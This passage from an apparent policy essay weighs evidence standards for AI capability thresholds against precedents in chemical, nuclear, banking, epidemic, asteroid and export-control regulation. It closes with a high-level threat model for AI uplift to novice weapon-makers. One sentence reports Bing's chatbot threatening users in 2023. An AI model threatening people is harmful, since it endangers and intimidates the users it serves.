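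Later evidence favoured both agencies. A national health survey found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead. This was strong evidence that petrol had been an important source, and it became available only because the use of leaded petrol fell. When a union later asked the same appeals court to make OSHA act faster on benzene, the judges called it undisputed that the chemical posed significant health risks (*In re United Steelworkers of America*, 1986).

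OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987. This time it estimated that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, far above Stevens's example of one in a thousand. In 1989 William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, two specialists in occupational disease, estimated that exposures above 1 ppm during the years of delay would eventually kill between 30 and 490 people. The range is wide because no one knew much about the effects of low doses, as Stevens had pointed out.

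The need for a record also favours whoever holds the data. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to American agencies, describes the danger of information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of their submissions. AI developers run many of the most detailed tests on their own models, so an agency that had to prove a significant risk would depend heavily on the companies it meant to regulate.

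### Rules that follow disasters

The three regimes described in the previous section were all shaped partly by disasters. The accident at Three Mile Island happened in March 1979, and in August 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made operating licences conditional on adequate emergency plans, including plans for the surrounding area. More than 1,000 American savings institutions (savings and loans) failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress created the capital triggers for banks in 1991, during that crisis, when the fund that insured bank deposits was also running out of money.

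The epidemic rules followed SARS, a new respiratory disease that infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed nearly 800. The first cases appeared in southern China in November 2002, but the Chinese government did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. The international rules at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2005 WHO's members replaced them with the current regulations, which cover any event that meets the criteria.

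Disasters produce rules about measured conditions because investigators reconstruct what the instruments showed, or would have shown, in the hours or years before, and legislators ask why nobody was required to act on it.

In all three cases, though, experts had developed much of the remedy before a disaster created the urgency and votes to adopt it. A task force of American nuclear and environmental officials recommended emergency planning zones about ten miles in radius in December 1978, three months before Three Mile Island, using calculations of hypothetical accidents. The economists George Benston and George Kaufman proposed graduated capital triggers for banks in 1988. WHO's members asked for the health regulations to be revised in 1995, eight years before SARS spread around the world.

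If legislators in a hurry adopt whatever experts have already prepared, it matters a great deal who has prepared an AI threshold and how good it is. But a government task force developed the nuclear zones, so officials can do this kind of anticipatory work themselves. That counts against premise 4, that regulators alone would have supplied the missing ingredient much later or not at all.

The cut in leaded petrol doesn't fit the pattern, because it was prompted by a statute that allowed early action and a lawsuit to enforce it rather than by a disaster. Congress gave EPA power over fuel additives in 1970 without any single lead disaster to respond to, and the damage scientists feared was slow and hard to see. It helped that lead also ruined the catalytic converters carmakers were about to install. Even so, EPA proposed its health rule, reconsidered it and proposed it again. The Natural Resources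 Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and in October 1973 a court gave the agency 30 days to decide. EPA published the final rule the next month.

### Numbers that limit delay

The savings and loan crisis grew partly because officials chose to wait. Closing an insolvent institution brings immediate costs and angers its owners, while the losses from leaving it open stay hidden for a time. In 1987 five US senators met regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, whose company owned Lincoln Savings in California. Lincoln failed two years later, costing the public more than $2 billion. An official bound by a fixed threshold can answer that kind of pressure by saying that the law leaves no choice.

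But savings institutions already had a capital requirement based on a measured number. In the early 1980s their regulator lowered it from 5 percent to 3 percent and let institutions count as capital several items that ordinary accounting would have excluded. As a result, many insolvent institutions looked sound. Congress seems to have learned from this. In the 1991 act it let regulators set most of the new capital thresholds, but it wrote a minimum for the lowest category into the statute.

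A number limits delay only when the official who must act on it cannot change it. WHO had simple criteria for phase 6 in 2009, but they did not prevent delay because the director-general also judged whether the outbreak met them. EPA had no number for lead, yet a court made it decide. An AI developer that writes its own threshold, runs its own tests and can revise both has about as much freedom to delay as the savings regulator had in 1982.

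### The dispute over AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes quickly, while evidence about new risks and remedies emerges slowly. Rules made before that evidence is available may be useless or harmful, but waiting for it may leave people unprotected.

One response is to delay costly rules until there is strong evidence for them. In September 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policy should rest on evidence that meets a high standard. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also objected that no solid evidence supported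 the computing-power thresholds in existing rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that month and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) disagrees with this position and quotes several versions of it. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, called it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

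That last remark is the calibration problem from the bank example, and it is correct but incomplete. A threshold set by guesswork could burden every developer for years and prevent nothing. But the lack of data doesn't support low estimates of the risk any more than high ones, and the bank example shows how easily an empty record leads people to recommend doing nothing.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They favour a broad set of defences and call resilience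 the most neglected of them.

Resilience means preparing society to withstand an attack or accident whatever its source. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, which hinders a would-be poisoner whether or not a chatbot helped him. This has an advantage over capability thresholds because nobody has to identify the dangerous model in advance. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and if they are right, one company's safeguards will not stop someone who can use another company's model.

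Governments that invest in resilience still need foresight. A government with a limited budget has to decide whether to spend it on DNA screening, hospital capacity or the software that runs water plants, and it needs a threat model to show where a barrier would help most. Screening every order for a known pathogen is also a different task from recognising a new one. The case for resilience therefore weakens the claim that governments need capability thresholds, but somebody still has to reason about harms that have not happened.

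Supporters of earlier rules argue that for some harms the evidence would come too late to use. A 2024 article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, acknowledges that nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur build a biological weapon, but says that ideally nobody ever will. It adds that if legislators start work only when a model crosses a danger threshold, and then take 24 months to pass a law, the harm may happen first.

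Casper and colleagues add that a good safety record can mislead, citing the space shuttle Challenger. It had flown safely nine times before it broke up in 1986, and those successes helped engineers to discount warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a vehicle that failed on 28 percent of its flights would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing nine in a row. A run of harmless AI releases is weaker evidence still, because each generation of models can do things the last could not, whereas a shuttle changes little between flights.

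Their other main argument is that a government that waits for evidence is relying on a supply that the industry partly controls. Companies employ or fund much of the research community, and some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen academics behind the 2024 statement had industry positions that the statement did not disclose, including a vice-president at Meta. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the argument for a high standard is sound.

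The history of MTBE, the additive that replaced lead in much American petrol, gives some support to each side. Refiners adopted it in the 1980s and 1990s because it was cheap and reduced smog. McGarity (2019) reports in *MTBE* that by the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country. He identifies five points at which EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the crisis. Waiting therefore did avoidable harm. But refiners needed a new additive partly because EPA had acted early against lead, so a precaution against one hazard helped to introduce another.

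The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest, because Casper and colleagues do not defend every kind of early rule. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these impose little burden and produce the missing evidence.

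They list fifteen evidence-seeking measures, such as registering the largest models, reporting incidents, paying for outside risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The United States and Britain had each fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

Most of these proposals would also suit people who want triggers based on anticipated capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues asked for a registry of capable models, tests for dangerous capabilities and a system for reporting harm after release. They also proposed a blueprint that matches conditions, including "specific model capabilities", to possible responses. This is very like an if-then commitment, as noted in the Transformer article. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB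 1047 and which one of the seventeen academics helped to lead, counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. Kapoor and colleagues plan repeated tests of whether AI can carry out open-ended AI research, to get early warning if AI begins to improve itself.

American courts have also been receptive to rules that gather evidence. OSHA's benzene standard required employers to start regular monitoring and medical examinations at a lower "action level" of 0.5 ppm, and nobody challenged that provision. Stevens suggested that an agency could set a cautious exposure limit and require medical tests below it to check whether the limit was right.

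OSHA later did something similar for cotton dust. According to a Justice Department brief, the agency found too little evidence of significant risk in cottonseed mills to lower exposure limits there, but medical experts unanimously recommended monitoring the workers, partly to find out how large the risk was. OSHA required the monitoring without lowering the limits, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the requirement in 1987.

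A capability threshold combines process regulation with substantive regulation. Nearly everyone in this dispute supports the process part, testing a model and reporting the result, in some form. The remaining disagreement is over the substantive part, which requires the developer to hold back the model until safeguards are ready. The Transformer article calls if-then commitments evidence-based because no restriction applies until a test shows that one is needed. But the test provides evidence of a capability, so a critic who wants evidence of added harm can accept the result and still deny that it justifies the restriction. Even the Transformer article calls it premature to write particular thresholds into law, and favors making companies adopt and keep to their own.

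How long regulators can safely wait depends on how often the harm occurs and how severe each event is. Cyberattacks are frequent and most are survivable, so officials can count them, compare those that used AI with those that did not, and correct a threshold that turns out to be wrong. A regulator who used the same method for an engineered pathogen would need at least one release to begin calibrating the threshold, and a single release could kill more people than all the reactor accidents and bank failures on record.

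## Regimes that act before the hazard has appeared

Reactors, banks and epidemics fit premise 1, that most established trigger regimes respond to a measured condition of a hazard that already exists. Regimes in which officials act on a forecast are a harder test of that premise. Governments and aid agencies use forecasts to release money before floods, warn about asteroids, set banks' capital, license reactors, prepare for animal influenza viruses and restrict exports of powerful equipment.

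If these forecasts are like the ones behind AI thresholds, AI rules have plenty of precedents. Koessler and colleagues note that estimates of likelihood can come from historical data, models or expert judgement. For premise 1 it is more useful to sort forecasts by the ground they rest on:

- **A process under way:** heavy rain has fallen upstream, and the water will reach the towns below in a few days.
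- **Past frequencies:** a known share of loans went bad in earlier recessions.
- **Physical theory:** the law of gravity determines where an asteroid will be in eight years.
- **A scenario with no instance:** someone has worked out how a harm could happen, but it never has, and no settled theory shows that it would.

AI capability thresholds are said to rest on the last of these.

### Floods and asteroids

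The Jamuna river floods northern Bangladesh almost every summer. For the 2020 season, the United Nations' emergency fund agreed in advance to pay for aid if two forecasts crossed set thresholds. Agencies would get ready if a forecast about ten days ahead showed a better-than-even chance of a flow that the river reaches only once in five years. They would act if Bangladesh's flood centre then forecast, five days ahead, that the water at one gauging station would rise 85 centimetres above the official danger level. The forecasts crossed the readiness threshold on July 4 and the action threshold a week later, and the fund released $5.2 million.

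The World Food Programme used part of the money to send about $53 each to some 23,000 households before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues later compared these households with similar ones that the programme had failed to reach in time. Those that got the money were 36 percent less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. The result suggests that the early payment helped, though this was not a randomised trial.

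This trigger is based on a process already under way, and forecasters can check their methods against decades of river records. European and Bangladeshi public agencies supplied the forecasts. The idea of tying money to forecasts came largely from aid organisations such as the Red Cross, which had been testing it for several years.

Asteroid warnings look much further ahead. Two international groups of observatories and space agencies, set up on the United Nations' recommendation, use these thresholds:

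- **Issue a warning:** the chance of impact exceeds 1 percent and the object is wider than 10 metres.
- **Start planning possible space missions:** the chance exceeds 1 percent, the object is wider than 50 metres and the impact would come within 50 years.
- **Prepare on the ground:** the chance exceeds 10 percent, the object is wider than 20 metres and the impact would come within 20 years.

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. A month later, astronomers put the chance that it would hit Earth on December 22, 2032 at 1.3 percent, and on January 29 the warning network issued its notice. The asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres wide, so it may or may not have been large enough to trigger mission planning. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on February 18, well below the threshold for preparations on the ground. Within a week the estimate had fallen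 to about 0.004 percent.

Astronomers expect the estimated chance of impact to rise and then collapse when an asteroid is going to miss. Suppose early observations show only that it will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3 percent. Better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 percent, even though nothing about the asteroid has changed. Once the line shrinks enough to exclude the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

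This trigger's false alarm rate can be calculated even though no asteroid has ever destroyed a city. Of warnings issued at exactly a 1 percent chance of impact, 99 in 100 should be false alarms. Astronomers calculate that chance using the theory of gravity, which they have tested on many orbits, whereas the false alarm rate in the earlier bank example had to come from past cases. In 2008 they discovered a small asteroid and correctly predicted that it would hit Sudan less than a day later.

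The effects of an impact are also partly known from past events. In 1908 an explosion over Siberia flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest, and in 2013 an object about 20 metres wide injured some 1,500 people around the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Astronomers at space agencies and universities do the calculations, but outsiders helped create the regime. In 2008 a professional association of astronauts proposed an international system for warnings and decisions, and the United Nations' recommendations drew on its report.

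### Bank stress tests

Stress tests are meant to compensate for the lag in banks' capital figures. Each year the Federal Reserve devises a hypothetical severe recession and calculates how much capital each large bank would lose in it. That loss determines how much capital the bank must hold now.

A bank might have common equity equal to 13 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which falls to 9 percent in the Federal Reserve's hypothetical recession. The Federal Reserve adds this 4-point drop to the bank's planned dividends for a year, worth half a point, and sets a buffer of 4.5 percent. With the ordinary minimum of 4.5 percent, the bank needs 9 percent in all. The buffer is never less than 2.5 percent, and the most important banks must hold more. If the bank's actual ratio falls below 9 percent, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses, even though the recession has not happened.

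The hypothetical recession is built from conditions close to ones that have already occurred. In the 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10 percent, as it had in October 2009, and house prices fell by a third, slightly more than they had in the years around that date. Federal Reserve staff write the scenarios and estimate the losses from records of how loans performed, so the forecast rests on past frequencies.

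That also limits what the tests can find. In February 2023 the Federal Reserve published that year's main scenario, in which interest rates fell, as they usually do in a recession. Silicon Valley Bank failed the next month because rates had risen. The bank was not due for its first test until 2024, but even if it had been tested, the falling rates in that scenario would have raised the value of its bonds.

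### Reactor accidents that had not happened

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, set up a committee of independent experts to review the safety of its reactors. Under the physicist Edward Teller, the committee proposed a rule for keeping people away from them:

radius of the empty zone in miles = 0.01 × √(reactor power in kilowatts)

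*WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) applies the formula to a 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, the site in Washington State that made plutonium for weapons, and gets a radius of five miles. A modern power reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would need a radius of 17 miles. The committee justified the distances by citing how little anyone knew. The distances soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, where the circles extended beyond the very large reservation.

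In 1962 the AEC adopted a siting rule based on a calculated dose. An applicant must assume that the core has released radioactive material, then calculate from the containment's leak rate and the local weather how much radiation people nearby would receive. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the release should be that of "a major accident, hypothesized for purposes of site analysis", which has generally meant a substantial meltdown. A person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area for the first two hours must receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, which is 25 times the dose at which a plant now declares a general emergency. An applicant who cannot meet the limit needs a larger site, better containment or a different location.

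The NRC reports that some people within the AEC thought it was too early to put such criteria into regulations. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

The rule is a less clear counterexample to premise 1 than it looks. No commercial water-cooled reactor had melted, but other reactors had had accidents. A fire at Windscale in Britain had spread radioactive iodine over farmland in 1957, and an accident at a small army reactor in Idaho had killed three men in January 1961. Doctors also knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what radiation does to people. The AEC still had to imagine how a working power station could release a large amount of radioactive material.

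For years, nobody could say how likely that route was. A 1957 AEC report estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people, but the AEC could only ask experts how likely such an accident was, and some refused to give a number. The AEC tried again in 1965, as Wellock (2021) describes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. One estimate, based on very limited operating data, allowed for a major accident as often as once in 500 years of reactor operation. Another, which mixed data with judgement, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The two differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and the AEC shelved the work.

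The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried once more in 1972, under pressure from a senator, the Environmental Protection Agency and opponents of nuclear power. Because its credibility was low, it hired an outsider, the MIT engineering professor Norman Rasmussen, to direct the study. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study took three years, cost about $4 million and involved 60 people, about ten of them AEC employees. Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day.

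The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, states that its team had to estimate the risks because it could not measure them. American reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, but pumps and valves had failed, and people had made mistakes, often enough to leave a record. The team drew event trees, which start from one failure and branch according to whether each safety system then works. For each system, the team also drew a fault tree, which traces that system's failure back to the parts and mistakes that could cause it.

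Suppose emergency cooling needs only one of two pumps, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But suppose a maintenance crew also disables both pumps by making the same mistake on each, one time in 1,000. Cooling then fails about 1.1 times in 1,000, eleven times as often. If a pipe leaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of a leak without cooling is about one in a million per reactor-year. The analyst can calculate this even if no such accident has ever happened, but its accuracy depends on how completely they have listed the routes to the accident and how well they have estimated the rate of shared mistakes.

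Experts had long treated a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, and in 1973 Rasmussen had given the AEC a preliminary figure of that order. The finished study put the chance at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, fifty times higher, which surprised even the people who produced it. The main contributors were small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, while most safety work had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The study also found that most meltdowns would do much less harm outside the plant than people feared.

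Some of the criticism of the study was justified. In 1978 a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the team had understated the uncertainties and had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error. The study's summary compared the risk of reactors with well-documented risks such as plane crashes, as if both were equally well known. In January 1979 the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

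Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island lost coolant through a valve that had stuck open, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had warned that a small leak could start such an accident and that the containment would probably keep most of the radioactive material in. It had not predicted that operators would misread their instruments and switch off pumps they needed. Bartel also points out that the team had studied a different reactor design.

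The headline estimate has held up less well. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years and at least five had melted down, roughly one for every 3,000 years of operation. The comparison is rough because it includes Chernobyl, where the reactor design was very different, and counts three meltdowns caused by one tsunami. Even so, the observed frequency is several times higher than the estimate, which is consistent with the reviewers' complaint about understated uncertainty.

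American regulators did not act on all of the study's findings. In 1975 it identified a total loss of power as an important route to a meltdown, but the NRC did not adopt a rule on such losses until 1988. The NRC made more use of the study after Three Mile Island than before. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, see the same delay elsewhere. For example, the United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several had failed.

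Today the forecasts are part of the law. Behrens and Özcan report that American operators must show that each reactor's annual chance of core damage is below one in 10,000. An optional licensing route took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It requires a probabilistic study or another systematic evaluation of risk. Applicants must also analyse postulated accidents in the older way, according to eCFR's *Analysis requirements*. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to revise its siting criteria and to concentrate some safety requirements on "credible, risk-significant scenarios" (NRC 2026), which would require someone to decide which scenarios are credible.

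### Animal influenza

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) scores influenza viruses that circulate in animals but not yet among people. According to CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool*, experts give a virus 1 to 10 points on each of ten elements, such as how well it binds to human cells, whether it spreads between laboratory animals and how many people it has infected. They then combine the points into one score for emergence, the risk that the virus will become able to spread easily from person to person, and another for its impact if it does.

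The elements carry different weights in the two scores. In the emergence score, human infections account for about 29 percent of the weight, spread between laboratory animals for 19 percent, and the availability of antiviral drugs for 1 percent. If more people catch a virus from animals and the experts raise the human infections element from 5 to 8, the emergence score rises by about 0.9. In the impact score, disease severity has the most weight.

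In August 2024 CDC published its assessment of an H5N1 bird flu virus taken from a patient in Texas. Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC raises bird flu risk assessment* gives the score as 5.79, within the moderate-risk range of 4.0 to 7.9. CDC (2024) stresses that the assessment tool does not predict pandemics or measure the immediate risk to the public, which CDC called low.

More than two years later, both descriptions still fit. According to CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026), the United States had confirmed 75 human H5 infections since 2024, three of them fatal, by November 23, 2026. It had found no person-to-person spread, and CDC still rated the public risk as low. This is little evidence of whether 5.79 was the right score, since a moderate chance of a pandemic at some unstated time is compatible with two years without one.

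No virus that CDC has scored with its tool has gone on to cause a pandemic, so nobody can check whether viruses that score 7 emerge more often than those that score 4. CDC says that the data are often scarce and that the scores depend on expert judgement. But the experts can study the virus itself in the laboratory, and they can draw on earlier influenza pandemics, to which animal viruses contributed genes.

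The tool also lacks part of a trigger regime, because no one is obliged to act on a score. It is meant to help officials decide which vaccines to develop, and the US government has used it to inform vaccine development and purchases, according to National Academies material on the tool. It is still a good example of a government agency assessing a danger that has not appeared. CDC built it with influenza experts from outside the agency, and both CDC and the outside experts supply the scores.

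### Restating the first premise

| Regime | Main ground of the forecast | What had not happened | Who supplied the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood aid | A process under way | Only this year's flood | Public forecasting agencies |
| Asteroid warnings | Physical theory | An impact on a city | Astronomers at space agencies and universities |
| Bank stress tests | Past frequencies | This particular recession | Federal Reserve staff |
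| Reactor siting, 1962 | Physical theory, applied to an assumed accident | A meltdown in a commercial water-cooled reactor | AEC staff and advisory scientists |
| WASH-1400, 1975 | Past failures of parts, combined by calculation | The same | A mixed team under an outside professor, paid by the government |
| Animal influenza scores | Past pandemics and laboratory evidence, combined by judgement | A pandemic of the virus concerned | CDC staff and outside experts |

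None of these regimes relies entirely on a scenario that has never occurred. The reactor and influenza regimes come close, but in both cases experts could study parts of the route to harm. Reactor analysts had records of failed pumps, and influenza experts have earlier pandemics and a virus they can test on ferrets. American rules on dangerous pathogen research, which require a review for certain types of experiment, come closer to relying on a purely hypothetical scenario.

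AI threat models can also use partial evidence. A researcher can measure how often novices fail at one laboratory step, with and without a chatbot, much as Rasmussen's team collected data on valves. But a reactor has a fixed design, which lets analysts list most of the ways it can fail. A terrorist might look for another route when one is blocked, so the long list of routes that made WASH-1400 useful is harder to complete for a deliberate attack.

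Premise 1 needs rewording, because regulators do act on forecasts and have done so since the 1940s. A better version would be: *Most established trigger regimes fire on a measured condition of a hazard that already exists, and those that act earlier usually rely on records of similar events or on settled theory.*

Like the nuclear planning zones, these cases count against premise 4, which concerns what regulators would have done alone. Government agencies commissioned or produced most of the forecasts, often through scientists who worked for or advised them. But regulators rarely worked alone. General Electric had pressed the AEC to use probabilities, and critics of nuclear power helped force the study that finally did so.

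### Export controls, the strongest challenge

Many export controls are effectively capability thresholds. They require a licence for equipment that can perform at a stated level, whether or not anybody has misused it. Governments applied the same kind of rule to AI models in 2026.

The best-known example is a set of missile export guidelines that seven governments agreed on in 1987. Under the guidelines, they would rarely approve the export of a rocket or drone able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The weight was roughly that of a crude early nuclear warhead, and the distance was about the shortest at which such a missile would matter in a regional war. The rule takes into account the trade-off between payload and range, so a rocket sold as carrying 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres is covered if it could fly 300 kilometres with 500 kilograms on board.

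Nobody has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at an enemy, so officials reasoned from a scenario. But both parts of that scenario had happened separately. German V-2 rockets had killed thousands of people in London and Antwerp, Iran and Iraq were firing missiles at each other's cities during negotiations over the guidelines, and nuclear bombs had destroyed two Japanese cities. The officials combined records of these similar events, so the case fits the restated premise.

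In September 2024 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to export certain quantum computers, which could be vastly faster than ordinary computers for some problems. The rule depends on a machine's error rate and its number of qubits, the units that store information and can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Machines with more qubits are covered at higher error rates. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits is covered if it makes no more than one error in 10,000 basic two-qubit operations. The limit for 100 to 199 qubits is one in 1,000, and a machine with 2,000 or more qubits is covered whatever its error rate.

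The main fear is that a rival could break the encryption that protects government secrets and bank transfers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could defeat the most widely used encryption methods, but his proof doesn't explain why the rule set a threshold at 34 qubits. When the rule appeared, a standard estimate was that breaking a common form of encryption would take about 20 million qubits with realistic error rates. The leading machines with published figures also fell short of the rule's thresholds. Quantinuum, an American and British company, had a 56-qubit computer that was among the most accurate in the world, but its error rate was roughly ten times too high for the rule to cover it.

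So governments had set a capability threshold before any publicly known machine had reached it. The harm it was meant to prevent had never happened, and theory predicts that harm only at a far higher level of capability. Britain, France, Canada and several other countries adopted nearly identical numbers. *New Scientist* reported in July 2024 that the governments it asked would not disclose the scientific reasons for them. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials had a detailed threat model that they kept secret or picked a point at which quantum computers become hard to simulate on ordinary ones.

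A performance threshold can go wrong when it rests on weak reasoning, as an older US rule shows. In 1996 the United States began to require licences for selling civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia computers that could perform more than 7,000 million operations a second. For military buyers the limit was 2,000 million. The government had relied on a study by academics at Stanford University. GAO reported in 1998 that the study had not assessed what those countries could do with such computers, and that officials had made no threat assessment of their own. By 1999 an Apple desktop computer had exceeded the military limit. In 2002 the government raised the threshold to 190,000 million.

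Other regulators have to assemble a record first, but officials wrote these thresholds with little evidence. They could do so partly because Congress has exempted most American export controls from the usual requirements for public comment and from much of the review under which courts struck down the benzene limit. Export controls also aim to preserve an advantage over rival countries, so an official who wants to stay ahead of China in quantum computing can restrict the best machines without knowing exactly which harm they would cause. A rule that requires a company to hold back its own product at home has to meet a higher standard, at least politically.

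The quantum rule is an exception to the restated premise, which still holds because it is qualified by "usually". The rule is stronger evidence against premise 3, that writing an anticipatory threshold needs something the precedents do not supply. Officials can evidently write such a threshold quickly and without a published threat model. But without one, they cannot show that the threshold is in the right place or know which safeguards should follow when a machine crosses it. A licence requirement avoids the second problem because an official can decide case by case. An if-then commitment has to name its safeguards in advance, so premise 3 should be limited to thresholds that do the same and that outsiders can check.

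## How a capability threshold is built from a threat model

Writing an if-then commitment requires starting from a feared harm and reasoning backwards to something a test can detect. Karnofsky works through the case of a model that can advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment is his own illustration, though several companies have similar rules. He calls the capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. The table divides his reasoning into eight steps.

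| Step | Question | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What should the rule prevent? | A chemical or biological attack that does catastrophic damage |
| Actor | Who might do it? | Someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise |
| Route | How? | By producing a weapon and releasing it |
| Present bottleneck | What stops them now? | They lack an expert's knowledge and experience |
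| Capability | What would remove the bottleneck? | Interactive advice that gives them a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent |
| Test | How would a developer find out? | Experiments with novices, or easier substitutes |
| Safety margin | How early should the developer act? | When tests suggest that the capability is near |
| Safeguard | What must be in place? | Determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's files |

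A developer that cannot provide those safeguards should not release the model or even store it.

### From the harm to the capability

A threat model specifies a harm, an actor, a route and a bottleneck. Few harms are serious enough to justify building a threshold around them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looks for capabilities that bring a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion, even after society has had an opportunity to react. A rule written in advance is most useful where the first case could be catastrophic. By contrast, if a model turned out to be very good at fraud, early cases might lead banks to improve their defences before the losses grew too large.

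For weapons, the argument is that expertise is the bottleneck. Someone with the right training could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, using materials that aren't particularly hard to get. Such an expert might also be able to guide a novice remotely, using pictures and video of the work in progress. Few people have the training, and very few of those want to kill on a large scale. A model that could take the expert's place would offer the same guidance to anyone with access to it, including people who want to commit mass killings.

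A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters to find the right bottleneck. Suppose a novice must complete five stages to build a weapon, with an 80 percent chance of success at each of four stages and a 2 percent chance at the fifth. His overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02, or about 0.8 percent. A model that makes one of the easy stages certain raises this to only about 1 percent, while one that raises his chance at the hard stage from 2 to 50 percent brings the total to about 20 percent. An evaluator who tested only the easy stages would miss the second model's much larger effect.

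If two of the five stages are hard, the novice starts with a chance of about 0.02 percent, and the same help with one hard stage raises it to only 0.5 percent. A threat model that overlooked the other hard stage would make the AI model look about forty times as dangerous as it was. Karnofsky similarly acknowledges that tight enough controls on materials, or on companies that make DNA to order, could make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. The danger of an AI model that fits the description in his tripwire therefore depends partly on what the novice can buy.

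### Testing for the capability

The most informative test would be too monstrous for anyone to run. Karnofsky imagines giving determined, reasonably talented novices basic equipment, the usual books and search engines, and the AI model, then asking them to make and release an actual weapon. A control group would get everything except the model. The difference between the two groups' success rates would be the model's uplift, or how much using it raises a person's chance of succeeding. Even this experiment would not show how many people outside the laboratory would ever try, or how many of them the police would catch first.

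Researchers can run a safer version with harmless tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work, such as growing a germ that does not spread among people but poses similar problems in the laboratory. How well the results apply to the real work depends on whether the substitute is as hard as the original, and on whether someone who can do the parts separately could put them together. These trials are also slow and expensive, so researchers are tempted to keep them small. If a model gave each novice a 10 percent chance of success, a group of 20 would have a 12 percent chance of producing no successes at all. With 50 novices, that chance falls to about half a percent.

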